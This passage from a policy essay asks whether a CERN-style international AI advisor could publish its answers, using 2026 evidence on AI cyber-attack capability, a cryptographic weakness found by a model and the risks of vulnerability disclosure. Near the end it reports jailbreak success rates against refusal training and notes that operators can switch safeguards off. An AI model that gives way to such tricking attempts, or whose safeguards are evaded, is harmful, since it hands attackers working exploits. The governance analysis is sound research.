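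These plans differ most from CERN in how they treat states that do not take part. CERN's papers are open to every country, whether or not it contributes. Under CFG's plan, even a partial member that paid its share would get only the less sensitive research and products that run on the project's own computers. Under MAGIC, members would stop selling advanced chips to a state that stayed out. The planners use access as a reward for joining, which a duty to publish everything would remove.

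### Who may read an answer?

Several of these plans specify who may use the system, but none appears to include a rule about who may read its answers. Suppose a member state asked how hackers might attack its electricity grid. Under Brundage's plan it would be entitled to ask, and under CFG's it might be a paying customer. Neither plan specifies whether the other members or the technicians running the system could see the reply.

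Each plan implies something about whether answers would be published. If LAION published the weights, anyone could question a private copy and keep the answers secret. The most open policy for weights would therefore make a duty to publish answers almost unenforceable. Brundage expects the project to use its best system on problems such as disease and to share the solutions with the world, so some answers would be public. MAGIC would distribute its scientific discoveries to all its members after checking that they were safe to release. CFG would presumably treat answers as private, as companies that sell AI services usually do.

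That may also explain why the planners left the matter out. They think of AI as a product, and customers expect confidentiality, whereas a laboratory's readers expect to see its results.

The omission is serious because answers can be a source of power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns that even a perfectly working "oracle", a system that only answers questions, could give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else. Its owners can act on its answers even if the system cannot act by itself. On that view, the rule about who may ask questions and read the answers is at least as important as the rule about the weights.

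Publishing an AI advisor's answers could also help competitors copy it. Ho and colleagues note that widely used models are hard to protect from imitation, because a competitor can train a new model on the original's answers. A project that kept its model's weights secret would therefore have a reason not to publish answers in bulk, even if each one was harmless.

### What governments have agreed so far

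At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought so, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the journalist Robert Wright. But he conceded that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed to it, and that international co-operation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". He also said he sometimes talked about an "international CERN equivalent for AI", where the world's best minds would take the final steps towards human-level AI together, with help from philosophers and social scientists. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't say what the institution would publish.

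The European Commission has compared two different projects to CERN. In 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. This became RAISE, a network for using AI in science, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funds RAISE and requires free access to the papers it funds. In February 2025 von der Leyen also compared a planned public-private partnership for building very large AI data centres to a "CERN for AI". The partnership is meant to let companies and scientists train their own models, so a company would presumably keep whatever it made. The EU's duty to publish apparently doesn't cover models that companies train in the data centres. Pataki and Reddel of CFG argue in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that Europe needs a much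 larger, dedicated effort.

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. The two governments will probably keep their incident reports confidential, since each would be slower to report an incident if it expected the report to be published.

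By early October 2026, no governments were known to have agreed to build or own an advanced AI system together. CERN's founders reached a provisional agreement less than two years after Rabi's resolution.

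## Whether a joint AI advisor could publish its answers on CERN's terms

Nobody has built a joint AI advisor, so evidence about what it could safely publish has to come from the AI systems that companies were selling or testing in 2026. Those systems are weaker than the imagined advisor, and many of them act on computers, whereas the advisor would only answer questions. If a 2026 system's output would be dangerous to publish, a stronger system's answers are unlikely to be safer, but a stronger system's answers might be dangerous even in a field where a 2026 system's are harmless.

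The precondition, that CERN could publish everything because its results gave little military advantage, is also too broad to test in one go. At least five facts about CERN lie behind it:

- Its treaty limits it to a list of subjects.
- Its findings are far from any practical use.
- Turning one into a weapon would take long industrial work that other states could probably see.
- Seeing a result early gives no state a decisive lead.
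- States don't have to reveal secrets to get results.

Particle physics happens to combine all five, so we can't tell from CERN's record how much each of them mattered. An advisor that answers any question would get some questions that combine only some of the five.

### One system for every subject

Such an advisor has no list of permitted subjects. This matters more because one AI system can have both harmless and dangerous abilities, whereas reactors and accelerators are separate machines. In September 2026, OpenAI credited its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with progress on decades-old problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to group theory, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). That month, OpenAI also rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had rated at that level.

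OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to be Critical. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI was judging its own product, and a company may want to advertise that its model is powerful. However, OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. That delay was expensive, which makes advertising a less likely motive for its judgment.

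### From an answer to an attack

CERN's discoveries are far from practical use because nobody can build anything with a particle that decays at once. In computer security, a discovery may be usable immediately. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file, so the same code was both the discovery and the weapon.

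Physical weapons also need large machines that inspectors can find, such as Iraq's calutrons. Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, have shown that a cyber-attack needs very little equipment.

AISI builds imitation company networks and has AI models try to break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

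The models started from a computer that could reach the network, without a password for the network, and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI had needed five months to design, build and secure the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An inspector would not notice a computing bill of $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run.

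The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without breaking into the outer ones. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do better with more money or a human guide. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it adds that many real networks may be less secure than this one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports.

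A more basic problem with using this test to judge an advisor is that the models acted by themselves. AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker, which is the only way an advisor could do harm. OpenAI's browser attack is the better guide, because an advisor's answer could include a program that exploits a flaw, and the advisor's owners could then publish it.

Outside computing, industrial work can still be a serious obstacle. A state that learned from an advisor how to enrich uranium would still need a plant. Biology is less reassuring, because a laboratory for growing microbes is much easier to hide. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an international report from January 2025 that found broad agreement that future models would significantly help people of average expertise in a field, including with creating new pathogens. That is a forecast,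 and it is even less certain what a reader could do with a single published answer.

### How long a lead lasts

The LHC collaborations have first use of their data for years, and no government seems to have worried that its rivals' physicists might see the data before its own did. The order in which people find out matters a great deal for software flaws, because anyone who learns of a flaw before the software's makers have fixed it can use it against everyone who runs the program.

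Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software and reports them to the software's maintainers. According to its public dashboard, it had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November 2026, and to its knowledge maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some reports were only days old, some flaws are minor, and more than 3,000 reports went out without an independent check, so a few may be false alarms. Even so, a government that had read all the reports first would have had many ways into other people's computers.

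Such a lead doesn't last long, because other states can ask other systems similar questions. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

How much a gap of that size matters depends on how fast the leaders improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, the leader's tasks would be longer than the follower's by a factor of

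2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 after four months, or 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8 after seven.

Two later models beat this trend, so the true factor may be larger. A secret answer about software would therefore lose much of its value within a year, as the same answer becomes available elsewhere. In physics, a lead of a few months can win a prize at most, but in four months GPT-6.2 Astra could repeat its 15-hour attack nearly 190 times. Those attacks would probably not be decisive between large states, since computers can be rebuilt, but they would still give a military advantage that a government would have reason to want.

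### What a question gives away

A state gives CERN money and people and gets physics research in return. Under the security reservation, it can withhold all its classified information without making the physics worse. But a state that withheld information from a joint AI advisor would get worse advice. To learn how hackers might attack its electricity grid, for example, it would have to describe the grid, including the weak points it already knew about.

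Even a question that contains no secrets shows what the asker is interested in. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned in September 2026 that a mere rumour about someone's research problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. He thought researchers might stop sharing promising ideas. If mathematicians have to be careful about what they are heard asking, a defence ministry would have to be much more careful.

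The owners could publish the answers and leave out the questions and the names of the states that asked. This would work for a question about a disease that exists in every country, but it would work badly for one about a particular pumping station, because the answer would also have to be about that station.

### Mathematics: a field where openness seems to work

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results and include solutions to hundreds of open questions. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians, which had urged AI companies to publish such results promptly.

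As at CERN, the machine stays with its owner and everyone can read the results. The manuscripts also seem to meet most of the conditions that made openness easy for CERN. Most theorems are far from any practical use, no state had to reveal a secret to get them, and a government would probably gain little from seeing a geometry proof early.

Readers can check a proof without the model that produced it, but nobody can check a measurement of the Higgs boson without data from the collider. Readers soon found a mistake, and according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 more. About 42 per cent of the main results had versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

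OpenAI was less open about how it got the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that, against the mathematicians' advice, the company did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that claims about the model solving problems in one attempt should be treated as unverified until others can use it. His objection concerns the model's abilities, not its proofs, which can be correct however they were produced. But governments that relied on an advisor would need to know how often it was wrong, and they could not learn that from its successes alone. OpenAI did at least disclose that it had tried about 4,000 problems.

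The release shows that a company can publish a large amount of AI-generated science quickly and without obvious harm, but not that a state would accept a duty to do so. OpenAI chose what to release, gained publicity from it, and had no duty to publish an awkward result.

Some pure mathematics would be awkward to publish because it can also weaken cryptography. In the summer of 2026, Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that is meant to resist quantum computers. The model found a hidden symmetry in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For the smallest version of HAWK, the symmetry cut the work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of finding the weakness at roughly $100,000 and the time at about 60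 hours.

Publication was safe because nobody was using HAWK yet and the larger versions remain impractical to attack. Even so, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and companies, and did not publish until 28 July. If a joint advisor's staff did the same, the other owners could reasonably ask why one government saw the result first. Anthropic also asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a code that people rely on, but does not answer the question.

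Checking answers also delays publication. Mythos Preview took a week to find a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. If an advisor produced such results every day, its staff would soon fall far behind in checking them, and its owners would have to publish them either unchecked or late.

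### Five questions under CERN's clauses

Suppose the owners of an advisor copy CERN's military exclusion, publication duty and security reservation word for word but leave out the list of subjects, and one owner then asks the five questions in the table.

| Question | Does the military exclusion bar it? | Must the owners publish the answer? | Effect of publishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this conjecture in geometry true? | No | Yes | Everyone has a new theorem |
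| Which protein should a malaria drug attack? | No | Yes | Research can start everywhere, but somebody may lose a patent |
| Is there a flaw in our hospitals' record software? | No | Yes | Attackers can use the flaw before hospitals fix it |
| Where is our rival moving its troops? | Yes | There is no answer to publish | None |
| What is the least our rival would accept in trade talks? | No | Unclear, because it is advice | The rival changes its position |

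CERN's clauses fully suit the theorem, unless it undermines an encryption method in use. They suit the drug target fairly well, with a delay for patents like the one ITER allows. Companies need years of trials to turn a target into a drug, so it would hardly matter who saw the answer first. The same biology might occasionally help someone make a disease worse, and the military exclusion would not cover that because the purpose here is medical.

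The software flaw is the worst case. A health ministry that wants to protect patients is doing civilian work, so the exclusion for military work doesn't apply. The answer is a new finding, so the owners would have to publish it. But Article II.1 sets no deadline, so they could wait until the software's makers had fixed the flaw and hospitals had installed the new version.

An open-ended delay could easily become permanent secrecy, but a ledger of delayed answers would let outsiders check on it. Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger with a hash of each finding, which is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once the text is public, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The ledger shows only the code and a date at first, then how serious the flaw is, and finally the details. If an advisor's owners did this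 with every delayed answer, outsiders would at least know how many there were and how old they were, but they couldn't detect an answer that had been left off the ledger.

CERN's clauses would bar the question about troops if a defence ministry asked it. But a relief agency might ask the same question to move refugees out of the way. Its purpose is peaceful, so the clauses would allow the question and require the owners to publish the answer, which both armies could then use.

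The military exclusion doesn't help with the last question either, because trade talks are not a military matter. If the answer counts as a result, the owners have to publish it, and it becomes worthless as soon as the rival reads it. An answer that counts as advice probably falls outside the duty to publish. The security reservation would let the asking state withhold its minimum terms from the advisor, but the advisor would then be missing the goal its advice should serve.

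So the exclusion blocks only the question about troops, and the question whose answer would do the most damage is allowed as civilian work. At CERN, the list of subjects rules out such questions before the other clauses apply.

### If every state sees every answer

A supporter of full publication could accept all this and reply that the danger comes from secrecy. Military advantage is relative. Suppose an answer is worth *a* to one state and *b* to another. The first state's advantage is

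*a* − *b*

If only the first state sees the answer, *b* is zero and that state gains the full advantage. If both states see it at the same moment and can use it equally well, *a* equals *b* and neither gains an advantage over the other. On this argument, governments don't need to limit openness to harmless subjects, because openness makes the answers harmless. Openness would also address Bostrom's fear that whoever controls an oracle could gain a decisive advantage.

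Secrecy also has drawbacks. A state that knows its partner has asked about missile defences, but can't see the answer, will tend to assume the worst. It may ask something similar in return, build a rival system or stop paying. Since competitors catch up within months, the partner would have caused this suspicion for only a short lead. Publishing each answer would also get it to the people who can act on it, including the engineers who have to fix a flaw.

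This is a good argument, but it assumes that *a* equals *b*, and states differ a great deal in what they can do with an answer. Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a large state with thousands of trained hackers and 3 to a small one with a few dozen. If the large state asks the question and keeps the answer secret, its advantage is 10, and publication reduces that to 7. If the small state asks instead, it is ahead by 3 while the answer is secret and behind by 7 once it is published. Small states would gain from seeing the large states' answers and lose by sharing their own. Krige's account of what the United States gained from an open CERN rests on the same difference between states.

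Even an exactly equal result can leave everybody worse off. When two states learn of the same flaw on the same day, neither gains an advantage, but each can damage the other until both have repaired their systems. This matters because repair is slow. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported had no known fix in November, and a fix doesn't help until people install it. As long as attack is this much faster than defence, each state also has a reason to strike first.

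CERN makes its results generally available. If an advisor did the same, its answers would also reach criminals and states outside the agreement. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If so, regularly publishing new flaws would give attackers more weaknesses to exploit. Giving all the owners equal access to the answers would not restrain these outside readers, who have no network of comparable value to lose.

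The argument about relative advantage therefore supports giving every owner the same answers at the same time, which is a weaker rule than CERN's. The argument about suspicion supports publishing to outsiders too, because a rival outside the agreement would be at least as suspicious as a partner inside it. A public ledger of delayed answers would help a little, since the rival could see how many answers the owners were holding back, but it would probably not be reassured if that number kept growing.

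### A charter for harmless subjects

CERN's founders avoided these difficulties by choosing the subject first. The owners of an advisor could do the same with a charter that allows only questions in, say, pure mathematics, astronomy and particle physics.

They could then keep the publication duty almost unchanged. Nobody would have to decide which answers were too dangerous to publish, so no government could hide an embarrassing answer by calling it dangerous. Rival states could take part together, as Iran and the United States have both had teams at CERN, because none would be helping another to arm. States would also have little reason to keep their questions secret.

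The members would give up most of what they wanted an advisor for. It could not help them defend their computers, plan for an epidemic or prepare for negotiations. They would use national or commercial systems for those purposes, much as CERN's founders took their reactor research to Euratom, and the race to build those systems would continue.

It is also unclear what such an advisor would offer that its members could not get elsewhere. European states built CERN together because no one country would pay for the accelerator. A mathematical advisor would have to compete with companies that already publish hundreds of results without a treaty. It might still be worth having because, unlike a company, a treaty organisation could not stop publishing whenever it liked, but that is a modest reason to build something so expensive.

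Confining a general AI system to a few subjects is harder than confining a laboratory. CERN has no reactor, so it can't run one. But an AI system that is good enough at mathematics will probably be good at attacking computers too, and its operators have to stop it from using that ability.

The usual method is to train the model to refuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, somebody who made 20 would succeed at least once with a probability of

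1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds other barriers, such as software that screens conversations and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. But a member state could assign a whole agency to the problem.

Whoever runs the system can also remove the refusals. OpenAI planned to offer Astra at two levels, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. AISI tested it with the cyber safeguards off. This flexibility is useful to a company, but the members of a joint project would have to trust whoever controlled the safeguards, or arrange that nobody could turn them off alone.

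The system would be safer if it contained no dangerous knowledge. Researchers are trying to erase particular knowledge from trained models, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that critics find the methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around. The three think it is too early to give up on these methods. Until they work, the members of a mathematics-only project would have to guard its model's weights as closely as any weapons laboratory would, because a thief could retrain the model for other subjects.

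A charter could restrict how people use the answers instead of what they may ask, as the Dubna laboratory's rules restrict the use of its results. But nobody can enforce such a rule on readers of a public document. Meta's licences for its open-weight models forbade military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway, as Özcan and colleagues note in a 2025 report.

The most promising way to confine an advisor may be to control the questions it is asked and leave the model unchanged. At CERN, a committee reads a visiting physicist's proposal before the physicist can use the accelerator. An advisor's owners could likewise end private access and have a committee of scientists from several member states choose the problems. A committee with a good staff could handle 4,000 problems, the number OpenAI gave its model.

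The committee would have to recognise dangerous questions even when they were worded harmlessly. Anyone who wanted to break HAWK could have asked about symmetries of lattices without mentioning codes, and the Anthropic researcher who guided the work was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The committee would need members with that expertise, and the right to delay some mathematical answers until users of a broken code had replaced it. It would also have to keep its list of accepted problems private until the answers were published, or other people with AI systems would solve them first.
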